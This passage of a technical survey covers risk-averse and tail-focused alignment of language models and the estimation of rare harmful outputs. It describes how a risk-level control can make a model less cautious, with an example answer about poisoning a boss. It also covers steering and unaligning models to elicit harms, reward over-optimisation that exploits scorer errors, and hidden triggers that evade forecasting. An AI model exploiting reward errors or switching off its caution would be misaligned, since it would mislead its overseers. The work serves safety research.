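To measure performance in the tail, the researchers randomly sampled 5,000 prompts and kept those whose own text scored worst. For film reviews, they kept prompts with a sentiment score of −2.5 or lower. The table gives the average score of the continuations of those prompts, where higher is better.

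| Method | Film reviews, GPT-2 | Film reviews, GPT-J | Jigsaw, GPT-2 | RealToxicityPrompts, GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | −2.61 | −2.67 | 0.35 | 1.66 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | −2.47 | −2.47 | 0.53 | 1.15 |
| RLHF | −1.16 | −1.51 | 1.69 | 2.56 |
| Risk-averse RLHF | −0.44 | −1.11 | 2.06 | 2.83 |

On the two toxicity tasks, the gain over RLHF was several times the standard deviation across three training runs. The evidence from film reviews is weaker. With GPT-2, the gain was 0.72, but the standard deviations were 0.37 for RLHF and 0.51 for risk-averse RLHF. The GPT-J results came from a single run, which covered only 70% of the training data because of a time limit.

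Risk-averse RLHF also beat RLHF across the whole range of prompts. Its average sentiment score on 5,000 test samples was 1.57 at α = 0.4, 1.74 at α = 0.3 and 1.76 at α = 0.2. Greater risk aversion slightly worsened perplexity, a measure of how improbable a fixed set of human-written text is under the model. Perplexity rose from 46.3 at α = 0.4 to 48.6 at α = 0.2, compared with 44.3 for RLHF.

The risk-averse model scored higher on average than the RLHF model, which is surprising because RLHF targets the average and the risk-averse method targets the tail. A likely reason is that the risk-averse model moved further from its starting point. RLHF maximises the average score minus a KL penalty, so a model with a larger penalty can have a higher average score. The perplexity figures fit this explanation. If it is right, part of the gain in the tail may come from stronger optimisation rather than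 from risk aversion. A comparison with RLHF at a lower KL penalty would help to separate the two.

### Worst prompts and worst responses

A low score can come from a difficult prompt or from an unlucky response to an ordinary one. A tail objective can therefore take two forms. The pooled form ranks all responses to all prompts together:

CVaR_α(R(X, Y)),

where the prompt X and the response Y both vary. The per-prompt form calculates CVaR separately for each prompt and then averages over prompts:

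E_X[CVaR_α(R(X, Y) | X)].

Suppose that two models answer 100 equally common prompts. Model D always scores −100 on one prompt and 1 on the other 99. Model E scores −100 in 1% of its responses to every prompt and 1 otherwise. With α = 0.01:

| Model | Mean | Pooled CVaR | Per-prompt CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| D (one prompt always fails) | −0.01 | −100 | −0.01 |
| E (every prompt fails 1% of the time) | −0.01 | −100 | −100 |

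The per-prompt objective gives D the same value as the plain mean does, because D's responses to any one prompt never vary. The per-prompt objective protects against unlucky samples but not against dangerous prompts. The pooled objective protects against both, but if every answer to a few prompts scores badly, those answers can fill the whole tail and exclude rarer failures on other prompts.

Chaudhary and colleagues optimise a pooled tail, since they generate one response per sampled prompt and rank the responses across the batch. They say they aim to focus on hazardous prompts, and their test also selects the worst prompts. However, *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) restates this risk-averse RLHF objective in the per-prompt form, which does not match the original algorithm. With one response per prompt, there is nothing to rank within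 a prompt, so the per-prompt objective would reduce to the ordinary average.

### One model for many risk levels

Liu and colleagues do optimise the per-prompt tail. They also make α an input to the model, so that an operator can choose a level of caution after training. Each iteration works as follows:

1. Draw eight prompts and give each a risk level from 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9.
2. Generate 32 responses to each prompt at its risk level.
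3. Use a small network to predict a target η for that prompt and risk level.
4. Assign each response the value η − (1/α)(η − G)⁺, where G is its score after the KL penalty. This is the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula with η as the target.
5. Update the model with PPO to increase the expected value, and adjust the target. The target rises if less than a fraction α of the responses fall below it, and falls if more do.

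The method keeps every response but gives the same value to all those above the target. To make the model depend on the risk level α, the researchers add five small sets of attention weights, which another network mixes according to α. This adds about 1% more parameters to the smallest model. Describing the risk level in the prompt gave less reliable control.

They trained Pythia models with 70 million and 2.8 billion parameters, as well as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They then tested each model at risk levels not used in training, generating 64 responses per prompt. The table shows the average score in the worst 20% and worst 80% of responses. The safety score is the negative of the Safe RLHF project's harmfulness cost, and the sentiment score is the probability that a classifier assigns to "positive".

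| Training | Safety, Llama 8B: worst 20% | Safety, Llama 8B: worst 80% | Sentiment, Pythia-70M: worst 20% | Sentiment, Pythia-70M: worst 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −2.70 | −2.26 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| Risk-averse RLHF, α = 0.1 | 8.59 | 9.25 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Risk-averse RLHF, α = 0.9 | 5.68 | 8.86 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| Risk-averse RLHF, a separate model for each test level | 8.63 | 9.42 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
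| Risk-conditioned, one model | 8.68 | 9.44 | 0.67 | 0.90 |

The risk-conditioned model did about as well as separate models for each risk level. On sentiment, training at α = 0.9, which is close to the ordinary average, raised the score in the worst 80% but lowered it in the worst 20% to below the original model's. The five runs varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 0.25, but the 2.8-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern. This suggests nearly risk-neutral training can improve typical responses while making the worst ones worse.

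On safety, the model trained at α = 0.1 also did better in the worst 80%, where the model trained at α = 0.9 should have done better. Either the extra caution did little harm on this task, or training at α = 0.9 ended far from its optimum.

Raising the requested risk level from 0.16 to 0.46 in Pythia-70M lowered the safety score in the worst 20% of responses from 8.55 to 6.12. When asked how to poison a boss, the 2.8-billion-parameter model refused at α = 0.2. At α = 0.8 it called the plan illegal but added that a licensed professional should supervise any attempt. Liu and colleagues warn that someone could use this control to make a model less cautious, and recommend that developers restrict its range in high-stakes uses such as medicine and law.

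### Risk at every token

*Risk-aware Direct Preference Optimization under Nested Risk Measure* (2025) applies a risk measure to the choice of each next token, given the text so far, using the same kind of recursion as the time-consistent measures in the previous section. The method's objective is to maximise a risk-sensitive advantage within a KL limit, which it converts into a loss for preference pairs.

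Applying a risk level to each token is very different from applying the same level to the whole response. With CVaR at α = 0.9, the imaginary opponent in the worst-case formula can multiply each token's probability by up to 1/0.9. Over 100 tokens, it can multiply the probability of a complete response by up to 1/0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 38,000. A per-token level that looks almost risk-neutral can therefore produce extreme risk aversion over whole responses. A per-token measure can also assign different values to two models with the same distribution of final scores, depending on where in the text the risk arises.

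*Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization via Risk-aware Stepwise Alignment* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, December 2025) is a later paper by the same lead author. It presents risk-aware stepwise alignment (RSA) as a constrained method for controlling risk during fine-tuning and contrasts it with approaches such as Safe RLHF.

### Targets for chosen quantiles

A developer may care more about one part of the distribution than an average over the tail. Wang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Expectations*, let the user request an improvement at any quantile of one or more rewards. Their method, quantile-guided alignment, adds terms to the RLHF reward that enforce these requests. In experiments on conversation and code generation, it significantly improved the targeted tails and maintained overall performance.

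A reward can enforce a quantile target, such as keeping the 1% quantile of scores at or above z. This target is met if no more than 1% of responses score below z. Training can enforce that limit by subtracting a Lagrange multiplier λ from the reward of every response that scores below z.

Such a target has the same weakness as VaR. If 0.5% of responses are catastrophic and the rest score above z, the model meets the target no matter how bad those catastrophic responses are. Targets at lower quantiles would help, but estimating those quantiles requires many more samples.

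### Comparing whole cost distributions

In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu and colleagues compare the trained model's whole cost distribution, pooled over prompts and responses, with the starting model's. The ideal is first-order stochastic dominance, which here means that the trained model's cost is no higher at any quantile. Such a model would be at least as safe on average, in the worst 10% of cases and in the worst millionth.

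Their method, Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD), uses a weaker condition. Let Q_ref(u) and Q_new(u) be the costs at quantile u for the starting and trained models. RAD maximises the RLHF objective subject to

∫₀¹ (Q_ref(u) − Q_new(u))⁺ du ≥ κ.

The left side adds up the improvements and counts every deterioration as zero. Suppose that, out of 100 responses, the starting model has a cost of 0 in 99 and 20 in one, and the trained model has a cost of −11 in 99 and 500 in one. The sum is 0.99 × 11 = 10.89, which satisfies the experiments' requirement of κ = 10. The sum would be the same however much higher the cost of the worst response was.

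The trained model's mean cost in this example is −5.89, so it would fail a Safe RLHF limit of −10. In its unweighted form, RAD's constraint is looser than a corresponding limit on expected cost, because every model that lowers the mean cost by κ satisfies it, and so do some models that don't.

RAD can also weight the quantiles. If only the worst 10% count, gains in the middle no longer help, but the same problem can occur within the tail. Suppose the ten worst of 100 responses each have a cost of 20 under the starting model. Under the trained model, nine have a cost of 8 and one has a cost of 200. The weighted sum is 0.9 × 12 = 10.8, which meets the requirement, but the average cost of the worst 10% has risen from 20 to 27.2.

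Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge the gap and prove that the weighted risk falls by at least κ minus the total weighted deterioration. The full reduction of κ is therefore guaranteed only if no quantile with positive weight gets worse. They state that deterioration shrinks during training and typically approaches zero near convergence.

The training signal protects only indirectly against a worsening tail. Each response receives credit for every improved quantile at or above its cost. Apart from a small smoothing effect, quantiles that have become worse add no credit. An extremely costly response receives no credit, which discourages it, but no more than any other response whose cost is above the highest improved quantile. The exact gradient of a quantile also divides by the probability density there, but the researchers omit this factor because the density is unknown. Density is usually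 low in the tail, so the omission weakens the signal from tail quantiles relative to those in the middle.

They trained the three-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-3B three times with each of seven weightings, and compared the results with Safe RLHF at a cost limit of −10. The starting model's average cost was about zero, so this limit matched κ = 10. The table shows four of the weightings. Positive differences mean a lower cost than under Safe RLHF, but the scale of the weighted differences varies between rows. The last column gives wins and losses against Safe RLHF on HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts, as judged by GPT-4o-mini.

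| RAD weighting | Responses rated safe | Difference in mean cost | Difference in weighted risk | HarmBench: wins / losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 92% | +7.9 ± 11.2 | +7.9 ± 11.2 | 38.0% / 39.8% |
| Worst 10% only (CVaR) | 97% | −12.5 ± 2.8 | +56.6 ± 10.4 | 28.6% / 24.9% |
| Around the 90% quantile (VaR) | 88% | −66.1 ± 46.7 | −3.0 ± 10.9 | 39.6% / 31.8% |
| Exponential | 96% | +8.2 ± 11.0 | +22.2 ± 10.0 | 28.0% / 19.9% |

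The cost model rated 93% of Safe RLHF's responses safe, a higher share than for RAD with equal or VaR weights. The CVaR version gives the clearest evidence that tail weighting works as intended, because its mean cost was higher than Safe RLHF's but its cost in the worst 10% was lower. The reward model rated the CVaR version less helpful than Safe RLHF and the exponential version about as helpful. Of the four versions in the table, the exponential one had the best ratio of wins to losses on HarmBench, though counting wins doesn't measure how serious each failure was.

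Every version had a lower weighted risk than the starting model, so improvements outweighed any deterioration in the part of the distribution that the weights covered. These results do not rule out a worse extreme tail, because the average over the worst 10% of outcomes can improve even if the worst 0.1% get worse.

### The worst tenth and the worst millionth

The risk levels in these experiments are large. Chaudhary and colleagues report α between 0.2 and 0.4, Chittepu and colleagues use the worst 10% of costs, and Liu and colleagues train at levels down to 0.1. Much rarer failures can also matter, since a system that gives 100 million responses a day and fails catastrophically on one in a million would do so 100 times a day.

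CVaR multiplies the weight of a rare failure by at most 1/α, which is ten at α = 0.1. If policy B lost 1,000 once in a million episodes instead of once in a thousand, and returned 11.2 otherwise, its CVaR at α = 0.1 would be about 11.19. This is still higher than the CVaR of policy A, which always returns 10. A would have the higher CVaR only if α were below about 0.00084.

Training at such a level would be difficult. Liu and colleagues train for 10,000 iterations, with eight prompts per iteration and 32 responses per prompt, which produces 2.56 million responses. A failure that happens once in a million responses would appear two or three times in the run. The method would also become noisier. Their bound on the mean squared error of the target's gradient grows with 1/α², so lowering the smallest α from 0.1 to 0.001 multiplies the bound by 10,000.

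Setting α = 0.1 may be less of a limitation than it looks, for two reasons. First, safety training often uses prompts that invite harmful answers. If one in 10,000 ordinary prompts resembles them, the worst 10% of responses to the training prompts correspond to about one in 100,000 responses in ordinary use. Second, common and rare failures may have the same causes, so that training against common failures also reduces rare ones. The HarmBench results offer limited support for this, since some tail-weighted models did better than Safe RLHF on unfamiliar prompts, but they do not measure the rate of very rare failures.

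### What the scores measure

In these experiments, "worst" means worst according to an automated scorer. A toxicity score is a classifier's confidence that a text is toxic. The classifier can identify insults and hateful language, but its score does not measure how much damage a response would do, so a polite answer with a fatal medical error could receive a low toxicity score.

Sentiment is even less related to harm, because a negative film review is not a safety failure. The task can still test whether an algorithm raises low scores. In one of Chaudhary and colleagues' examples, the prompt calls a film awful and its plot stupid, and ends with "The acting". The risk-averse model continued with "was fantastic and I loved". That continuation contradicts the review but scored 0.69, compared with −1.50 for the RLHF model's continuation.

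The scale of the score also matters. Liu and colleagues convert toxicity to a probability, so no response can have a cost above 1. An obvious insult may already have a cost close to 1, so even a far worse response can't have a much higher one. The harmfulness cost from Safe RLHF has a wider range, but it mainly reflects how consistently annotators object to a response.

Focusing on the tail also magnifies scoring errors. If all responses were equally good and the scorer's errors followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the worst 10% by score would average about 1.75 points below their true value. Harmful responses that the scorer mistakenly rates highly do not enter the tail.

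Liu and colleagues used the same scoring models for training and for their main tests, and caution that optimising against such models can produce superficial improvements. They therefore also had another language model, Google's Gemma 4 31B, rate the responses of the Pythia-70M versions. On safety, it slightly preferred the separately trained risk-averse models to the risk-conditioned one (win rates of 52.5% to 56.4%), and it preferred the risk-conditioned model to the untrained one in every comparison. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, address the mismatch between automated scores and human judgement in the tail. Liu and colleagues suggest that people could score several responses to each prompt and average the worst. At 64 responses per prompt, a 1,000-prompt test would need 64,000 human ratings.

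## Estimating harms too rare to sample

Every tail objective described so far learns from bad outcomes that turn up in the training samples. If an outcome has probability p, the chance of missing it in n independent samples is (1 − p)ⁿ. To see it at least once with 95% confidence, a developer needs

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, or n ≥ about ln(20)/p ≈ 3/p.

This comes to 3,000 samples for a one-in-a-thousand event and three million for a one-in-a-million event. Measuring the event's probability p takes more samples. With n samples, the relative error of the estimate is about 1/√(np), so an error of 10% requires 100/p samples, or 100 million for a one-in-a-million event.

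By the same formula, a developer who finds no failure in 3,000 responses can rule out only failure rates above about one in 1,000.

Training batches are smaller still, and at α = 0.01 a batch of 512 contains about five tail samples. Policy B's true CVaR is −89.9, but the estimate from such a batch is 11.2 if the batch contains no disaster and −191 if it contains one. A one-in-a-million failure would appear in about one batch in 2,000.

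Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, point out that standard reinforcement learning directly lowers the probability of a bad response only when it samples that response. As training succeeds, the response becomes rarer and receives fewer direct corrections. Any further decline has to come from what the model learns on other responses.

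### Sampling from a more dangerous model

Rare harmful answers occur in models that look safe in ordinary tests. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five safety-trained models, without jailbreaks. For each request, they compared each model's single most predictable answer with 10,000 random samples.

| Model | Requests with a harmful single answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
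|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

An automated judge labeled which answers were harmful, and its mistakes accumulate too. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer for 63% of requests, even if every answer were harmless. The right-hand column may therefore overstate the danger.

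Importance sampling, which sped up CVaR training in Tetris, can also reduce the number of samples needed here. The responses come from a second model q, the proposal, which misbehaves more often:

estimated probability = (1/n) Σ h(yᵢ) · π(yᵢ)/q(yᵢ),

where h is 1 for a harmful response and 0 otherwise. Suppose that a harm has probability one in a million under π and 10% under q, and that q raises the probability of every harmful response by the same factor. Each harmful sample then has a weight of 0.00001. With 1,000 samples, about 100 are harmful, and the relative error is about 9.5%. Direct sampling would need about 110 million responses to match that.

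The correction works badly if q almost never produces some of the failures. Suppose half of the harm's probability comes from a wording that q produces once in a billion samples. Nearly every run of 1,000 samples will miss that wording and give an estimate of half the true probability. About one run in a million will include it, with a weight of 500, and give an estimate of around 0.5. These rare high estimates make the average over many runs correct, but almost no single run gives an estimate close to the true probability.

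Angell and colleagues build the proposal by activation steering: they take the average difference between a model's internal activations on unsafe and safe examples, and add a multiple of it to the activations as the model writes. To keep the proposal close to the original model, they can mix the steered and original models' token probabilities or switch back to the original after the first few tokens. The method matched estimates from 10,000 direct samples using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples.

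These estimates also varied greatly with the wording of a request. Llama-3.1-8B had an estimated 1.3 in 10 million chance of giving a harmful answer to a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, but the estimate for one non-adversarial paraphrase was 28%. The first figure is far too small to confirm with 10,000 direct samples, yet the contrast suggests that a precise estimate for one prompt is a poor guide to the risk from similar prompts.

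*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) tested much rarer events, with independently estimated reference probabilities. Its method changes the model's weights to make the event more likely, and strengthens or relaxes a penalty on divergence from the original model according to how uneven the importance weights become. Unlike activation steering, the method does not need examples of the rare event to begin with, but it does need a differentiable score that points towards the event. The tests covered more than 300 events on GPT-2 and the 2.6-billion-parameter Gemma-2, with probabilities down to one in a billion. In the most easily verified set, which concerned the presence of particular tokens, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as direct sampling for events rarer than one in 10 million, counting the training of the modified model.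 With 128 samples per estimate on GPT-2, 95% of estimates for such events were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true probability. That is accurate enough to distinguish one in a million from one in a billion, but the events were much easier to define than harm.

### Splitting a rare event into commoner steps

Another approach, splitting, divides a rare event into stages. If a response must pass three stages to cause the harm, each with a 1% chance given the previous one, the probability of harm is 0.01³, or one in a million. With 10,000 independent samples at each stage, about 100 pass each time, and the combined relative error is about 17%. Direct sampling would need about 34 million samples to reach the same error, while splitting uses 30,000. It is hard to find intermediate stages that lead towards the harm, because a partial response may give little sign of how it will end.

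Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) apply a related idea to text in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*. Their method samples only from the original model, but periodically shifts the sampling budget to partial responses that look more likely to end in the rare event. It does not require a trained proposal distribution, and it improved on direct sampling in safety-related tasks with small and large models.

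Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, instead repeatedly cut a response short and let the model rewrite the rest, accepting changes in a way that favours extreme scores. They then reweight the results to recover the original distribution. They tested this on a small model trained on children's stories, looking for completions that were unusually hard to read. With about as many generated tokens as 4.2 million direct samples, the method reached probabilities orders of magnitude lower than those samples did. Readability changes gradually from one text to the next, which helps the search. But in Yang and colleagues' comparison, the method found no instances of events with verified probabilities below about one in 100,000.

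### Extrapolating from the worst prompts

A developer can also measure risks large enough to observe and extrapolate from them to a larger scale. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measures the elicitation probability of each test prompt, which is the chance that one response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. It uses these measurements to predict the highest elicitation probability among many more prompts of the same kind.

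Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that −log Q(n) often follows a power law in n when n is large, where Q(n) is the elicitation probability that one prompt in n exceeds. Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability P to a score, −log(−log P), fit a straight line to the ten highest scores, and extend the line to larger n.

Suppose the fitted line gives an elicitation probability of one in 10,000 for the worst prompt in 100, and one in 1,000 for the worst in 1,000. Then −log Q falls from 9.2 to 6.9, so each tenfold increase in prompts multiplies it by 0.75. The line therefore forecasts a probability of 0.56% for the worst prompt in 10,000 and 2.1% for the worst in 100,000.

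Most of the team worked at Anthropic, and they tested the method on Claude models with requests about dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability of a harmful output among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, and 86% when the team used 900 prompts to predict the result for 90,000. They were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a log-normal distribution to all the prompts. Most of these tests measured the probability of one specified dangerous sentence, because it can be computed exactly in a single pass through the model. A smaller test with repeated sampling also gave accurate forecasts.

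The forecasts assume that future prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts, so attackers who adapt can invalidate them. The line is also fitted to only ten points, which may all reflect one common kind of failure. If a model had a hidden trigger phrase that no test prompt contained, the fitted line would not reveal it.

### Estimates from a model's internals

Finding an input that causes a failure can be much harder than estimating how often failures occur. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash. Finding an input with a particular hash is practically impossible, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the output as random.

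They tested this idea on transformers with one, two and four layers. The task was to estimate how often a chosen token would be the model's top prediction on prompts of random tokens. They ran about 4.3 billion prompts to establish the true probabilities, which lay between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times.

One method splits each internal activation into a part pointing towards the chosen token and a remainder. If the two are independent, each first part can be combined with every remainder, so 65,536 activations yield about 4.3 billion artificial combinations. The method did better than direct sampling but worse than importance sampling over prompts.

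*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) revisited the comparison. Wu and Hilton had adjusted all the estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a developer would not have in practice. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no suitable prompt and returned zero. The activation method avoided zeros but tended to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu's own method, which applies splitting to activations instead of text, was best or nearly tied for best when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally. When underestimates counted much more, the older activation method did best because of its upward bias. A cautious developer may prefer that bias when the harm is catastrophic.

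Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, used no samples. They approximated how a network's weights transform the distribution of inputs, layer by layer. Using as much compute as 5,695 samples would need, the method had a relative error under 30% for probabilities of around two in a million. However, these were simple networks with random weights, and the method has good guarantees only for such networks, not for trained ones.

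### Errors where data are thinnest

Better sampling does not help if the scorer gives the sampled responses the wrong scores. A cost model's training set of 100,000 labelled responses has less than a 10% chance of containing even one example of a one-in-a-million failure. False alarms can also outnumber real harms. Suppose that one response in a million is harmful and that the scorer gives its worst score to that response and to 0.1% of harmless ones. A million responses then contain one real harm and about 1,000 false alarms. Training on the worst-scored 0.1% would mostly teach the model to avoid harmless responses.

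Optimisation adds to the problem because it changes which responses the scorer evaluates. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, explains that a reward model that predicts preferences well on its training data is not guaranteed to do so on responses from the policy trained against it.

The usual protection is the KL penalty, but Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that it can fail. They write the learned reward as U = V + X, where V is the true value of a response and X is the scorer's error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of values above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential in t. If U is heavy-tailed under the starting model and has a finite mean, there are policies with arbitrarily high average reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence from that model.

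The proof shifts a little probability to extreme rewards. Choose a threshold t and raise the probability of rewards above t to c/t. The average reward rises by roughly c or more, whatever the threshold. The divergence is approximately

(c/t) · log[(c/t)/Pr(U > t)].

If c = 10 and the tail is heavy, with Pr(U > t) = 1/t³, the divergence is about 0.15 at t = 1,000 and about 0.0003 at t = 1,000,000. With an exponential tail, Pr(U > t) = e⁻ᵗ, the divergence stays near 10, so the gain still incurs a large penalty.

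If V is light-tailed, its average must return to roughly the starting model's level as the divergence approaches zero. The extra reward then comes entirely from error. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

This result does not require the error X to be independent of the true value V. It assumes that the reward depends only on the finished text, as in ordinary RLHF. It shows that such policies exist, not that training will find them, and a bounded reward rules them out. The more reassuring result needs more assumptions. If V and X are independent and light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, relaxing the KL penalty makes the true value grow without bound. Kwa and colleagues think independence probably fails in practice, which could explain why reward models with light tails are still over-optimised.

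Researchers looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. Scores of text written by Llama 7B-chat looked roughly normal, while one test on random tokens was ambiguous. A deliberate search for high-scoring text found nothing worth exploiting, though it covered only a tiny part of the possible texts. Using the best result in 1% of responses would have raised the average reward by about 0.02 at a divergence of 13.35.

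Later work has not found the problem in ordinary reward models either. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) reports that common open models often look light-tailed on familiar prompts, so its experiments create heavy tails artificially. It studies a penalty based on Rényi divergence, which can weigh large changes in probability more heavily than KL divergence does. In the example above, the Rényi divergence of order 2 rises from 11.5 to 18.4 between the two thresholds, while the KL divergence falls almost to zero. For best-of-n selection, in which a reward model picks the highest-scoring of n responses, *Whether or Where?* (2026) proposes checking the reward model's tail before deployment, but the check requires an independent way to verify the answers.

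### From estimates to training

Most of this work is meant for evaluating models. Jones and colleagues use their forecasts to assess risk and to decide which model should generate attack prompts, and Angell and colleagues propose using theirs to guide deployment decisions. Wu and Hilton suggested also training a model to lower its estimated probability of failure. If the estimate comes from importance sampling over prompts, this amounts to adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that cause failures and train on them. Training on an estimate computed from activations could in principle reduce failures that no search has found.

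There is little evidence for that so far. Wu and colleagues trained a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16 by minimising a loss that was calculated instead of estimated from samples. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, and the task involved no rare harm.

Zhao and colleagues come closest to using rare-event methods as a training signal for language models. Their method, RePULSe, adds a second term to ordinary reinforcement learning that lowers the probability of responses drawn from

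σ(y|x) ∝ π(y|x) · exp(−k · r(x, y)),

where k sets the emphasis on low rewards. With k = 1, a one-in-a-million response that scores 10 points below all the others has a probability of about 2% under σ. Because π would almost never produce it, a separate proposal model learns to find such responses and keeps learning as π changes.

In a small test, DistilGPT2 completed the phrase "This man is a" with at most two tokens, so the researchers could calculate the total probability of offensive words exactly. Standard methods reduced that probability quickly and then made little further progress, while RePULSe reduced it much further with almost the same average reward. RePULSe needs about twice as many samples per update, so the comparison allowed it only half as many updates. In other experiments, RePULSe also gave a better balance between average reward and bad outputs, and made models more resistant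 to adversarial prompts.

This puts rare-output sampling at the third grade of carry-over (published experiments). However, RePULSe uses the sampled responses directly rather than minimising an estimated probability of harm. The reward model alone determines which responses count as bad, so scoring errors affect RePULSe as they do other tail objectives.

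## The same methods used for solution diversity and answer length

RePULSe looks for a model's rarest bad answers. In mathematics and programming, a developer may care more about the rarest good ones, because a checker can pick one correct solution out of many failures. The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then

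pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Suppose model F always solves one of two problems and never the other, while model G solves the first 90% of the time and the second 5% of the time. On a single attempt, F averages 50% and G averages 47.5%. With 32 attempts per problem, F still solves 50%, but G reaches about 90%, because a 5% chance of success per attempt becomes an 81% chance of at least one success. G's extra failures only use computing time, but when an agent's failures do damage, repeated attempts increase the risk. If each attempt has a 5% chance of a harmful action, the chance of at least one in 32 attempts is also 81%.

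### Risk-seeking GRPO

Standard GRPO often improves pass@1 but leaves pass@k flat, or even below that of the original model. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, attribute this to the starting point. A pretrained model already strongly favours a few kinds of solution, and training on the average reward concentrates it further on those. Their method, RS-GRPO, uses the exponential criterion with its sign reversed, so that it favours the best outcomes instead of avoiding the worst. For each prompt it maximises

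(1/β) log E[exp(βr)], with β > 0.

For β near zero this is the mean reward, and as β grows it approaches the highest reward that the model can obtain. The only change to the algorithm is in the advantage of each response:

Aᵢ = (1/β) · [exp(βrᵢ) / (group mean of exp(βr)) − 1].

When every answer is simply right (1) or wrong (0), this formula has a plain interpretation, which Yu, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring More, Reasoning Better*, derive. It equals the ordinary advantage rᵢ − p̂, where p̂ is the share of correct answers in the group, multiplied by

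(e^β − 1) / (β(1 − p̂ + p̂e^β)).

With β = 2 and groups of 16 answers, the multiplier is 2.28 if one answer is correct, 0.76 if eight are, and 0.46 if 15 are. The only correct answer to a hard problem therefore gets an advantage of +2.14, and the only wrong answer to an easy problem gets −0.43, so RS-GRPO gives the rare success five times the weight of the rare failure. Standard GRPO, which unlike RS-GRPO divides by the standard deviation, gives them +3.87 and −3.87.

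With β = −2 the two weights swap. Jiang and colleagues note that negative values of β make the objective risk-averse, but their experiments use only zero and positive values. A version that concentrates on rare failures would therefore differ in code by a minus sign, though it would still need a reward that reflects them.

A small experiment shows why weighting rare successes can help. An agent chose among 100 actions with fixed rewards. The best action earned 1.0, but the agent initially strongly favoured one that earned 0.6. With β below 4, it settled on the 0.6 action, and with β of 4 or more, it found the best one. Jiang and colleagues proved that an ordinary policy-gradient step can lower the probability of the best action when another action also earns more than average. A large enough β prevents this for any given policy, but raising β beyond a certain point makes each step smaller.

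They then trained five language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. The table gives results for three of them, averaged over six mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Before training: pass@1 / pass@32 | GRPO: pass@1 / pass@32 | RS-GRPO: pass@1 / pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 6.7% / 30.5% | 21.4% / 37.5% | 21.3% / 42.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 4.9% / 28.7% | 26.6% / 45.3% | 28.6% / 48.3% |
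| Qwen3-4B-Base | 14.8% / 38.4% | 27.7% / 48.1% | 30.3% / 53.1% |

RS-GRPO raised pass@32 by three to five points in these runs without a real loss in pass@1. On the 7B model, an algorithm that optimises pass@k directly did better on pass@32, reaching 51.0%, but its pass@1 was only 26.2%. Such algorithms stop learning from a problem once the model solves it often enough, whereas RS-GRPO's multiplier at β = 2 never falls below 0.43.

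The gains came with lower reliability on easy problems. Compared with GRPO, 8% of problems went from never solved to occasionally solved, while 3% went the other way. But 3% also went from always solved to usually solved, while only 1% went the other way. This tradeoff is worthwhile if a checker filters the answers, but not if each answer goes straight to a user.

Risk-seeking training has the same sampling problem as the methods for rare harms. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, 98% of groups of 16 contain no success, and every advantage in those groups is zero. This may partly explain why Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct still scored below their original versions when k was large. Jiang and colleagues suspect the best policy was too far from the starting point for training to reach.

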